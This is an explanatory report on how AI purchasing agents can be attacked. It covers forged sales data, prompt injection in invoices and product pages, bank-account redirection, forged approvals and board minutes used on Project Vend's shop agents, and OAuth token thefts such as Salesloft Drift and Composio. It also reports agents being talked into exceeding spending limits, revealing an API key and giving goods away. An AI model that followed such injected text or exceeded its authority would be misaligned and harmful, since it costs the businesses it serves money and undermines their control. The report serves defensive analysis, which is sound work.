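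*Flowr* (2026) describes a set of agents for supermarket chains. Its procurement agent calculates order quantities from demand forecasts, stock levels, suppliers' lead times, minimum order quantities and past prices, then drafts purchase orders. Each draft goes to another agent to send to the supplier and, at the same time, to a person to approve. Unless the second agent waits for that approval, the person can only try to cancel an order that the supplier already has.

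### The forecast and the reorder

The agent first reads records of sales and stock. A customer can falsify these records by placing an order they never intend to pay for, and an employee or intruder with access to the sales system can alter them directly. A dishonest kit supplier could do this to gain extra sales, and a competitor could do it to tie up the company's cash in stock it doesn't need. Neither has to plant an instruction, because the agent over-orders when it applies its normal rule to false numbers.

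Suppose the company forecasts demand as the average of the last four weeks, aims to hold four weeks' forecast in stock, and orders each week's recorded demand plus any change in that target. If *D* is recorded demand, *F* the forecast, *S* the target stock and *O* the order in week *t*, then:

*F*ₜ = (*D*ₜ + *D*ₜ₋₁ + *D*ₜ₋₂ + *D*ₜ₋₃) / 4

*S*ₜ = 4*F*ₜ

*O*ₜ = *D*ₜ + (*S*ₜ − *S*ₜ₋₁)

In week 1, someone enters a fabricated sale of 100 brackets, which calls for 100 kits. Real sales stay at 500 throughout.

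| Week | Recorded demand | Forecast | Target stock | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 600 | 525 | 2,100 | 700 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 500 each week | 525 | 2,100 | 500 each week |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 6 | 500 | 500 | 2,000 | 500 |

The false sale raises the week 1 order by 200 because the rule counts it twice. The company orders 100 kits to replace stock that never left the shelf, and another 100 because the forecast has risen by 25 a week and the target covers four weeks. Orders then return to normal until week 5, when the false sale drops out of the average. The target falls back by 100, so the company orders 100 fewer kits than it sells. That leaves 100 surplus kits, worth $1,200. If the stock system deducted the false sale, those kits are also missing from its records, and the company may not find them until someone counts the shelf.

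More generally, if the target covers *k* weeks and the average runs over *n* weeks, a false sale of *x* units raises the first order by *x*(1 + *k*/*n*). Averaging over 12 weeks instead of four would cut the increase from 200 kits to about 133. But the company would respond more slowly to real changes in demand, and it would still end up with 100 spare kits. Hiding real sales has the opposite effect and, if repeated, can run the stock down.

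The error grows as it moves up the supply chain. If the kit supplier plans by the same rule, it treats the company's extra 200 as real demand and orders an extra 400 from its own sources. This amplification is called the bullwhip effect. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) studies it with the Beer Game, an exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next. Human players reliably produce the effect, and *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found that teams of language-model agents do too, although their orders varied much less than people's. Agents' orders can also differ from one run to the next even when demand and stock are identical. This makes false data harder to spot, because an odd order may have no outside cause.

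A filter that looks for injected instructions will not catch forged demand figures, because they contain no instructions. Conventional planning software would make the same mistake with the same figures, but an agent may also accept figures from a customer's email or an attached spreadsheet, which more people can forge.

### Choosing a supplier and agreeing a price

To choose between kit suppliers, the agent reads quotations, catalogue pages, certificates and reviews. The sellers write much of this material themselves. A seller who can sway the agent's choice wins an order at a high price, and a fake seller may collect a deposit for goods that don't exist.

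*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where some agents bought for customers and others sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wanted one to three items, such as dishes from a Mexican restaurant or jobs from a contractor, plus one or two extras such as parking. The buying agent searched, exchanged messages with sellers, received offers and paid. An order that missed any requirement counted as worthless, regardless of price.

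For the manipulation test, businesses altered their own descriptions in one of five ways: invented awards, invented popularity, scare stories about competitors, a mild prompt injection or a strong one. A sixth condition used honest descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the five. GPT-4.1 also resisted them well, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the strong injection in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, the injections often redirected every payment to the manipulative business. The two open models also paid more to businesses that invented awards or popularity.

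All the models also tended to accept the first offer that arrived, a weakness that no seller had to create. First offers won 60% to 100% of the time and third offers almost never did. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage at 10 to 30 times, but it was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where first offers won 60% of the time and third offers 13.3%. A sham supplier with an automatic quotation system could win orders just by answering within seconds. Conventional software could remove this advantage by holding all quotations until a deadline and then showing them to the agent together, in random order.

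The buying agents did worse when they had more choice. With 100 search results instead of three, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests someone could degrade an agent's choices by filling a catalogue with shell suppliers, though Bansal and colleagues did not test that. Their agents also made one-off purchases from strangers and did not learn from earlier purchases, whereas a purchasing team usually knows its main suppliers.

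Attackers can manipulate which product an agent chooses even when the buyer has to sign for the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has buyers authorise purchases through cryptographically signed "mandates". A signature can prove that nobody altered an order after the buyer signed it, but it doesn't protect the agent's choice before then. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) attacked an agent built on the protocol and found that simple instructions in product descriptions could change how it ranked the products.

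*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen et al., 2026) ran a longer test with newer models. It put 18 models in charge of online shops for a simulated year, each with ¥100,000 to start and a choice of 576 suppliers based on data from the Chinese platforms Taobao and Tmall. About a quarter of the suppliers turned fraudulent. A fixed program made the suppliers' decisions and a language model only put them into words, so a buyer could not talk the language model into a better deal. GPT-5.6 Sol made the most money, finishing with ¥1,431,425, but came 16th in avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but its profits were middling.

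GPT-5.6 Sol's total already includes whatever it lost to fraud, so good trading more than made up for bad suppliers in that market. A real company could do worse, because the simulated cheats did not target the easiest buyer. Criminals who find an agent that pays them will come back, and a firm that chose the agent for its profits in a trial might not have checked how it handled fraud.

According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), Walmart has deployed language-model agents from the vendor Pactum to negotiate small, routine contracts with thousands of suppliers, and other vendors manage procurement negotiations for Boeing and BP. In the study's simulated negotiations, agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint gain, though they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. These are good results for honest parties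 with private information about costs and prices, but the study did not test counterparts who lie about their identity. An agent that nearly always reaches agreement would be a liability when dealing with a sham supplier.

### Delivery and the three-way match

After the order goes out, the agent reads the haulier's booking messages, the delivery note and the receipt that records what arrived. A supplier who ships 450 kits with a delivery note for 500 gains $600 if nobody notices.

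The three-way match should catch a short delivery. Accounting software compares the purchase order, the delivery receipt and the invoice, and holds the payment if they disagree. The check works because the documents come from different people. The company writes the order, its dock staff count the goods for the receipt, and the supplier sends the invoice. If the agent fills in the receipt from the supplier's delivery note to save the dock staff typing, the supplier has in effect written two of the three documents, and the match will pass even if goods are missing.

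### The changed bank account

An attacker who wants the whole payment can leave the goods alone and change where the money goes. At the example company, the fraud would run like this:

1. A thief learns who supplies the kits, perhaps from a delivery label or the supplier's own list of customers, and emails the purchasing team a document on copied letterhead. It could be a notice of new bank details or a price list with an instruction hidden in it.
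2. The agent takes the sender for the supplier and changes the account in the supplier master record.
3. The thief waits. The agent orders 500 kits as usual, the real supplier delivers them and the dock staff count them in.
4. The supplier sends a genuine invoice for $6,000.
5. The three-way match passes. All three documents show 500 kits, and the order and invoice agree on the price.
6. The payment run looks up the account in the master record and sends $6,000 to the thief.

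The match confirms that the company owes the money but doesn't check where the money should go. Companies have good reason to pay the account in the master record instead of the one printed on the invoice, since otherwise anyone could forge an invoice with their own account on it. But this makes the record a more valuable target. The supplier will often be the first to notice a false entry, when its money doesn't arrive. If the company pays weekly and the supplier takes three weeks to complain, the thief has collected $18,000.

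The finance employee who releases the payment sees a familiar supplier, an expected amount and a successful match. A phone call to a number already on file would have exposed the false notice at step 2, before any money moved.

*A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, gives the example of a similar fraud in which a hidden instruction in an invoice makes a financial assistant replace the supplier's account number with the attacker's. An attacker can also plant a false payee in the agent's memory. In a test in *After the Attacker Leaves* (2026), a forged question-and-answer block on a product page got an agent to save a false payee for later orders.

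A malicious document may not need to contain an instruction. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares two attacks on an agent whose incoming text passes through PIGuard, a filter for prompt injections. The first attack contained explicit commands, and the filter removed almost all of it, leaving a harmless fragment. The second was a complete bill with a notice that the payment destination had changed. No sentence in it read as a command, so the filter let it through, and the agent paid the attacker and reported the bill as settled. This is a single worked example with a payment of 0.01, so it gives no success rate. This kind of fraud is hard to filter because a real supplier who has changed banks would send much the same notice.

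### The same fraud against people

When the target is a person, this fraud is a form of business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate a business mailbox and persuade an employee to send money to the wrong account. Business email compromise was the second most costly kind of crime, after investment fraud, in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The report puts total losses above $20 billion, and an FBI summary attributes $3 billion of that to business email compromise.

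*FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, from the law firm Adams and Reese, puts the losses more exactly at $3.046 billion from 24,768 complaints in 2025, compared with $2.77 billion from 21,442 complaints in 2024. The 2025 average is about $123,000 per complaint. These totals are based on victims' reports and include forms of the fraud that don't involve suppliers.

People lose billions to false payment requests, so an agent doesn't have to be unusually easy to fool to be worth attacking. Agents also give thieves some advantages, because they read every message in full at any hour, and a thief who can buy the same product can test wordings on their own copy first. An accounts clerk, by contrast, might know the supplier's bookkeeper and think a notice of new bank details sounded wrong. But clerks get tired and hurried, and many approve changes to bank details that they should have checked.

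### Invoices that argue for their own approval

When deciding whether to approve a payment, the agent reads the invoice, the supplier's standing with the company and any notes on file. The supplier writes the invoice and can include free text that the agent may treat as a reason to pay. *OWASP FinBot Lab* (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026) turns this weakness into a workshop exercise. Trainees try to break FinBot, a practice vendor management system whose agents register suppliers, check invoices and make payments. FinBot inserts the description field of each invoice directly into the invoice agent's prompt.

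Trainees first use that field to make the agent reveal its rules, such as the threshold for automatic approval and how it treats urgent invoices. They then register a supplier that sounds vague enough to get a low trust rating and submit an invoice for more than $10,000 with a plain description. When the agent rejects it, they resubmit the same amount from the same supplier with a description that appeals to urgency, authority and business continuity, and the agent approves it. The workshop slides describe the result as an unauthorised approval of $25,000.

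Since the designers wanted trainees to succeed, the exercise can't show how often the attack would work on a real invoice agent. FinBot's rules also set a speed priority of 0.9, which pushes the agent towards quick approvals. The weakness could exist in any system that mixes a supplier's free text with the information it uses to make decisions. In the final exercise, trainees add a check outside the model that intercepts the agent's tool calls and blocks any that would mark an invoice as approved. This stops the attack but also keeps the agent from approving legitimate invoices, so a working system would need a finer rule, such as one based on the amount and the trust rating.

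Forged approvals in internal notes can also mislead an agent. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test on a customer-service agent running Gemini 3 Pro, which could grant at most $100 in store credit per incident. The attacker tried to get $325 by planting false manager approvals in the case notes and order data. In its reply, the agent cited the invented approval and named the manager. The example company's agent would face the same problem if an attacker added a false note to a supplier's file that the finance director had already agreed to an exception.

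A company might ask a second agent to look for fraud, for instance by comparing the account on each invoice with the one in the master record. That would catch the theft of the $6,000, because the genuine invoice still shows the supplier's real account. One attack in *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) tries to make the agent dismiss real mismatches in this kind of check. It plants a reconciliation note that explains certain mismatched account numbers as left over from a bank migration, and it changes the agent's working instructions so that the agent consults the note. The attacker needs write access to the agent's files, which is much harder to get than the company's email address.

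### Persuading the agent that ran a shop

The best-known trials with real goods involved an office shop. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers over Slack. It could also email wholesalers, though Andon Labs secretly played their role.

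Employees often got discounts from Claudius by asking, without hidden text. Other customers then used those discounts to bargain down prices they had already been quoted. Claudius gave away goods from crisps to a tungsten cube, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. One employee questioned the 25% staff discount because nearly every customer was staff. Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes but was offering them again within days. For a while it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. No attacker caused that mistake, but money sent to a wrong account may be as hard to recover as money sent to an attacker.

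Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Anthropic gave it better records, including what each item had cost, and added a second agent as chief executive to approve its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable in spite of the chief executive, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Fixed procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them, helped more.

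Even then, an employee with no evidence convinced Claudius that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member had been elected to the job. It still had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to make every purchase.

Anthropic then lent the system to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks from mid-November 2025. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*, Claudius started with $1,000 and could make single purchases of up to $80. Joanna Stern reported in the Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it declared a day of free goods. Another cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging,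 and it set every price to zero. Claudius also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, even though the console costs several times the $80 limit. The shop was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

The second version, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the chief executive agent, did better for a while. Then a journalist produced a forged company document and minutes of a board meeting that never happened. According to the minutes, the board had suspended the chief executive's power to approve decisions and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on, the chief executive agent accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again. This is the most relevant part of the trial for a purchasing team, because an agent appointed to supervise another accepted the same forged papers.

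Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context filled up, and an Anthropic manager said the model had fewer guardrails than the version the public uses. The journalists were also trying to make the shop fail, with permission and for fun. The trial shows that people with no technical skill can gradually get an agent to fail if they have enough time and can see its replies, but a company can't use it to estimate how often its own agent would fail.

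Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured the effect of that persistence. They had one language model attack another in 945 trials across 21 scenarios, with up to 15 attempts per trial. On the first attempt, attacks never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded in 7.9% of trials against Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 trials, while those without this history never succeeded.

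A purchasing agent that explains why it rejected an invoice therefore helps the sender write the next one. Remembering earlier attempts can also help the defending model, and in another test it cut the attack success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. An agent that treats each email as a new case lacks this protection unless other software counts each sender's attempts.

In one of the 21 scenarios, which resembles supplier selection, the attacker has to get a particular vendor a score of at least 70. In a follow-up with all three models, this worked in 6 of 45 trials. After the researchers told the models to prefer the main task text over later additions that contradicted it, the attack worked in 1 of 45, but the numbers are too small to be sure that this instruction made the difference. The models had no real tools, so an attack counted as successful when a model wrote the wrong answer.

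### Evidence of actual theft

Nearly all of these results come from simulations. Only the vending trials put real goods at risk, and they involved small sums and had the owner's consent. None of the studies identifies a company that lost money because a criminal manipulated its purchasing agent. The security agencies' case of a compromised procurement agent is hypothetical.

Articles for business readers often describe such frauds as if they were already happening. SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, written by an executive at a security company, warns that hidden text in an invoice or shipping manifest can make an agent change order volumes or approve fraudulent transactions. The only attack it names is EchoLeak, the data-theft flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and that flaw did not involve purchasing. *The Invisible Death of Customer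 Loyalty*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, describes how a shopping agent might add a hidden gift card to an order or trigger a refund for goods that nobody returned. The article says that language models helped draft these scenarios, and it names no victims.

Training material can add to the confusion. Oakley and Modalavalasa's slides list an agent that approves a $50,000 invoice because the description claims the chief financial officer has approved it. The example appears under the heading "What Goes Wrong", followed by a promise that trainees will do it themselves that day. Someone who saw only the first part could mistake a classroom exercise for a real fraud.

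Official statistics don't settle the matter either. The FBI's 2025 report was the first to count AI-related complaints separately, and it put their losses at $893 million. But PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* describes these as cases where criminals used AI, for example to create fake profiles and personalised conversations. A company whose agent had changed a supplier's bank account details would probably report business email compromise. Its loss would then be hard to distinguish from the rest of the $3 billion in that category, especially if nobody had checked whether a person or an agent made the change.

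## Stolen credentials and excessive permissions

The thief had to get a false notice past the agent to redirect the example company's $6,000. A thief who holds the agent's access token can bypass the agent and send commands directly to the mailbox or the ordering system, because most tokens work for whoever presents them, like a hotel key card.

### How an agent gets access

Office services usually issue tokens through OAuth, a standard that lets people connect an application to their account without giving it their password. Suppose the head of purchasing connects the agent to the company's mail:

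1. She clicks a button in the agent's settings. The agent's application sends her browser to the mail provider with a list of the scopes it wants, such as reading mail or sending it.
2. The provider asks her to log in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and shows her the scopes on a consent screen.
3. She agrees, and the provider sends her browser back to the application with a code that works once and expires within minutes.
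4. The application's server sends the code to the provider, along with proof of its own identity. It gets back an access token and, if it asked for lasting access, a refresh token.
5. The application attaches the access token to each request. The provider checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the request.
6. The access token expires, often after about an hour. The application then sends the refresh token and receives a new access token, without involving the head of purchasing.

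The refresh token is more useful to a thief because they can keep using it to get new access tokens. The password and second factor are used only in step 2, so neither stops someone who already has a token. The Hacker News' *The Back Door Attackers Know About* (2026) warns that these grants don't lapse when employees change their passwords or leave. Providers' rules vary, but a company shouldn't rely on either event to end an agent's access.

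Agarwal, writing for the security company Averlon, explains that an application connected to Google keeps the tokens on its own servers. The safety of a company's mail therefore depends partly on the agent operator's servers. Some systems instead use API keys, which are long strings that an administrator copies into the application's settings and which often have no expiry date.

### Whose account the agent uses

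The head of purchasing's consent lets the agent act as her, within its scopes and the limits of her own account. She can probably see contracts and salary discussions that have nothing to do with delivery slots, so the agent may be able to see them too. The mail system may also log the agent's actions under her name, so an investigator who finds a deleted message can't easily tell whether she or the agent deleted it.

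Companies often connect ordering and finance systems through a service account, which belongs to no particular person. If several programs share one, it must have every permission that any of them needs, and its log entries don't show which program acted. Replacing its key means updating all the programs at once, which gives companies a reason to delay. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that attackers can steal keys that stay the same for long periods or that several agents share.

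The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, keys and permissions. The company can then see what the agent did and switch it off without locking out a person or another program. The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of approved agents and denying access to any agent or key that isn't in it.

Giving an agent its own identity doesn't show whom it is acting for. If a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to see contract prices asks for them, an agent with access to the contracts can become a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. A company can prevent this by allowing an action only when both the agent and the person asking have permission for it. But the example company's agent often starts work in response to an email from a supplier, who has no permissions in the company's systems, so only the agent's own permissions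 limit what it can do.

### Stealing the token or steering the agent

A thief can use a stolen token from their own computer without going through the model, so filters for injected instructions and checks in the orchestration layer have no effect. The company instead has to make the token expire, tie it to something the thief lacks, detect requests from unfamiliar locations, or revoke the token.

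An attacker who steers the agent with injected text may never see the token. The agent sends the requests from its usual server and renews its token as normal, so a short token lifetime doesn't help much. Limiting the agent's permissions and checking its requests outside the model do help. Revoking the token stops the attack, but it also stops the agent's legitimate work.

An attacker can also prompt an agent to reveal its credentials. An agent dashboard at the AI research organisation METR was exposed to outsiders, according to Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*. An attacker found the dashboard, prompted the agent to reveal the API key for its model provider, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the credits used would have been worth about $600,000.

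IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents' security flaws* describes a test by the identity company Okta. Okta's researchers gave OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, full access to a computer and assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account. They persuaded the agent to display an OAuth token in a terminal window, but Telegram couldn't show the window. They then reset the agent so that it had no record of what it had done, and told it to take a screenshot that could be posted in the chat. Jeremy Kirk of Okta said such attacks have to be "long and slow". The attacker also started with the user's own channel to the agent, which is far more access than a stranger with an email address has.

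The risk of theft also depends on how the agent stores its credentials. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* points out that OpenClaw kept every API key in one unencrypted file that all its add-ons could read. One malicious add-on could therefore steal the keys to every connected service.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, thieves used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, an AI sales assistant owned by the software company Salesloft, to copy data from other companies' Salesforce systems. Those companies kept their customer records in Salesforce and had connected Drift to it.

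Google's threat-intelligence group describes the theft in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). From 8 August until at least 18 August, the thieves queried records of accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, and exported large volumes of data. They then searched the data for passwords, Amazon Web Services access keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google's analysts concluded that the thieves mainly wanted credentials to break into more systems. The thieves deleted their query jobs, but the logs survived.

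Affected companies reported losing business contact details and customer relationship records, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, an alert from the law firm McDermott. Some believed the thieves wanted customers' contact and support information for later attacks. A supplier's list of customers and contacts would help someone planning to send those customers false bank details.

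Google's report doesn't say how many organisations the thieves reached. Larsen told the news site CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", according to Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*. The Hacker News says, without the word "potentially", that the thieves accessed the systems of more than 700 organisations, and names Cloudflare and PagerDuty among those affected.

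On 9 August the thieves also used tokens for a separate connection, Drift Email, to read messages in what Google calls a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts connected to Drift, not others at the same company. In its first report, on 26 August, Google passed on Salesloft's view that customers without a Salesforce connection were unaffected, but two days later it told all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

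According to McDermott, Salesloft confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June 2025 and had stolen the tokens. The Hacker News suggests that the thieves got them through earlier phishing, but Salesloft's account is the better evidence. If the intruders took the tokens in those months, the tokens still worked at least five weeks later.

On 20 August, 12 days after the earliest known data theft, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Google later revoked the Drift Email tokens and disabled the connection between Drift and Google Workspace. Revoking the tokens centrally worked quickly once the companies acted, but it could not recover the copied data or change the passwords in it.

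### Two thefts of agents' tokens in 2026

The next year, thieves stole tokens from companies whose products gave AI agents access to other services. Context.ai had offered an office suite in which agents could act in a user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, a web infrastructure company, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Vercel's own settings appear to have let the employee grant this access.

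Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems in March 2026 and later shut those systems down. It learned only in April, with information from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken users' OAuth tokens and used one to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. Shutting down the systems didn't cancel tokens the intruder had already copied.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Workspace account and used it to reach some of Vercel's internal systems, which held settings that in some cases contained credentials. Vercel had stored the settings marked "sensitive" in a form that no one can read, and it found no evidence that the attacker had accessed them. The attack compromised the credentials of a limited number of customers. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security said that none of this required "a novel AI attack technique".

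The second company, Composio, runs connectors for other companies' agents. According to Material Security, users authorise Composio's agents to act in their GitHub, Gmail or Slack accounts, and Composio stores the tokens. On 21 May 2026, an attacker broke in through one of Composio's own AI agents, which monitored its systems and reported connector failures. Composio (2026) says the attacker used this agent to gain higher privileges in the systems that automatically repair connectors, and eventually to run code in the environment where agents' tools execute.

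The attacker compromised tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections, 12 Gmail connections, one Google Calendar connection and a few others. Composio puts the total at about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies that it had well over a million active connections. Another 5,241 API keys were in a cache that the attacker probably reached. Composio has not said what data the attacker read with any of these credentials, so these figures don't show how many victims there were.

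The attacker also used employees' Gmail tokens to get into internal Composio services that let employees log in through an emailed link. The example company's agent poses a similar risk if password-reset messages arrive in the inbox it reads.

Cutting off access was harder than it had been for Drift. Composio revoked tokens at about 100 services and deleted every API key for its own platform created before late on 22 May, which stopped customers' software from working until they created new keys. It could not revoke some connections, which it put at under 5% of the total, so users had to revoke them with each provider. It also warned that deleting a connection in Composio doesn't necessarily cancel the provider's token. Hyperagent, a Composio customer, reported in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that its own systems were intact, but it had to warn its customers because Composio held some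 of their GitHub tokens.

Attackers are also starting to target credentials from AI applications. Biometric Update reports that Google found a server with more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign, reported by Amazon, in which attackers' agents took keys from exposed AI applications and used them to pay for more searching. These attackers mostly wanted free use of models, but an exposed application may also hold the keys to a mailbox or an ordering system.

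### Permissions that nobody has reviewed

The damage depends on what the token or the agent is allowed to do. In the hypothetical procurement case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the compromised minor tool did not need the authority it inherited from the agent. If the tool had held its own token, limited to its small job, the attacker would have gained only the access that job required. A log that recorded both the agent and the tool behind each request would have given investigators somewhere to start.

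The excessive permissions of the agencies' calendar bot and email assistant are simpler to fix, by limiting each to the calendar or inbox of the person it serves. Both mistakes are easy to make because a broad permission works the first time, while a narrow one may cause an error that someone has to investigate.

A permission that was correct when granted can also become wrong later. The agencies describe a hypothetical support agent that uses another company's scheduling component, which received broad access at start-up. After an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on the stored decision to allow it. The attacker can then use account-management functions that should require a fresh check, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

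Few companies look for such leftovers systematically. In research by Material Security that The Hacker News cites, 80% of security leaders called unmanaged OAuth grants a critical or significant risk, but 45% of organisations did nothing to monitor them at scale, and another 33% relied on manual methods such as spreadsheets. Material Security sells protection for cloud accounts, so it benefits from these figures, but the gap between concern and monitoring is consistent with what happened at Vercel.

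### Making a stolen token less useful

The agencies recommend replacing long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when a job is done. A thief who steals a ten-minute access token can use it for at most ten minutes. If the thief also steals the refresh token, they can use it to get new access tokens, so the short lifetime gives little protection. Instead of giving the agent a refresh token, a company can have a separate service issue a new access token for each job. The company then has to protect that service, and the agent stops working when the service fails.

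A company can also bind a token to a cryptographic key. The application signs a short proof with its private key for each request, and the provider rejects the token without that proof, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. OAuth has extensions for this, but the provider has to support them. The key also has to be stored where an attacker who steals the tokens can't reach it, which rules out keeping both in the same database. An attacker who can run code on the application's server may still be able to make the server sign requests.

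Restricting a credential to known network addresses is a cruder form of the same idea. After its breach, Composio limited each customer's existing API keys to addresses the customer had used in the previous two weeks. Valid keys then stopped working for customers on changing networks, and Composio had to explain why. The restriction also fails against an intruder inside a company's own systems. Biometric Update describes a case in which an attacker ran AI agents from a victim's cloud infrastructure, so the agents' requests came from legitimate addresses.

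Keeping secrets out of the model's context would have prevented the agent in METR's case from revealing its key. Composio's *Keeping API tokens out of the LLM context* describes a design in which the model outputs only the name of an action and its details, and a separate program, called a broker, attaches the credential, which the model never receives. But the broker will still carry out an injected request if the agent has permission for it, and a broker that serves many customers collects all their tokens in one place.

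Encryption only partly solves that problem. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes encrypting stored tokens and attaching them to requests inside a separate container for each tool call. Encryption protects the tokens if someone steals a copy of the database, but the running service still has to decrypt a token to use it, so an attacker who controls the service may be able to decrypt tokens too. After the breach, Composio said it was moving towards letting customers hold their own encryption keys.

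### Limiting what the agent can do

Narrow scopes help against both stolen credentials and injected instructions, because neither gives an attacker permissions the agent lacks. But the provider defines the scopes, usually for whole functions. A mail provider may offer a scope for sending mail but none for replying only to known suppliers. An ordering system may store a supplier's phone number and bank account in one record, with a single permission to edit both. To set a narrower limit, the company has to put a small program of its own between the agent and the system that accepts only the requests the company wants to allow.

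Separate tokens for reading and writing limit the damage from a theft if the company stores them in different places. They don't limit the damage from an injected instruction if the same agent can use both at any time. To limit that damage too, the company has to make the write token available only for tasks that need it, or give it to a different agent that doesn't read outside mail.

OAuth also allows an application to exchange a broad token for a narrower one. Before the agent books a delivery slot, for example, the orchestration layer could trade its general token for one that works only on the dock schedule and expires in a few minutes. A compromised booking tool could not use that token to open the mailbox. But the general token still exists, and someone or something has to choose the narrow token for each job. If the model chooses, an injected instruction can make it request the wrong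 one.

The agencies recommend a central service that verifies both identity and permission at every request, which would remove the stale approval in their support case. The service has to be fast and reliable, because the agent can't work without it. It also checks only what its rules specify. If the rules allow the purchasing agent to edit supplier records, a change of bank account caused by an injected instruction passes the check every time.

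### A smaller set of permissions for the example company

Suppose the example company set up its agent in a hurry and gave it the head of purchasing's account for mail and calendars and a shared service account for everything else. The table compares the permissions of those accounts with a set that covers the same routine work.

| Task | Before | After | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
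| Read mail | Read, change and delete mail in her account and the shared inbox | Read the shared inbox only | Read prices and contracts sent there |
| Answer mail | Write to anyone in her name | Reply from the shared address to contacts on file | Mislead a supplier, or send data to a supplier's hijacked mailbox |
| Manage the calendar | Read and edit every calendar she can open | See when colleagues are free; edit the delivery calendar | Move or cancel delivery entries |
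| Book delivery slots | Change any booking or dock setting | Create and move bookings for open orders | Fill the dock at the wrong times |
| Order goods | Create, alter and issue any order | Draft orders with existing suppliers, up to a set value | Draft unneeded orders |
| Update supplier records | Edit every field | Edit delivery contacts and opening hours | Put in a false delivery contact |
| Queue payments | Create a payment to any account | Queue payment of a matched invoice to the account on file | Queue a payment that staff meant to hold back |

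The agent would get its own identity, with separate tokens for the mail, ordering and payment systems. Staff would move password-reset messages to an inbox the agent couldn't read. They would also review its permissions whenever its duties changed and cancel any it no longer used.

The most valuable change is that the agent can no longer replace the bank account in a supplier's record, even if an email leads it to try. The $6,000 fraud therefore fails at the second step unless a person makes the change. The new reply rule also blocks the simplest way to send private data to a stranger, although an attacker who controls a supplier's mailbox can get around it.

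In return, the company loses some convenience, because someone has to answer new suppliers, enter bank details and deal with orders above the limit. That seems reasonable for tasks that are rare or expensive to get wrong, but it would not be for routine confirmations, which are the reason for having the agent.

### NIST's work on agent identity

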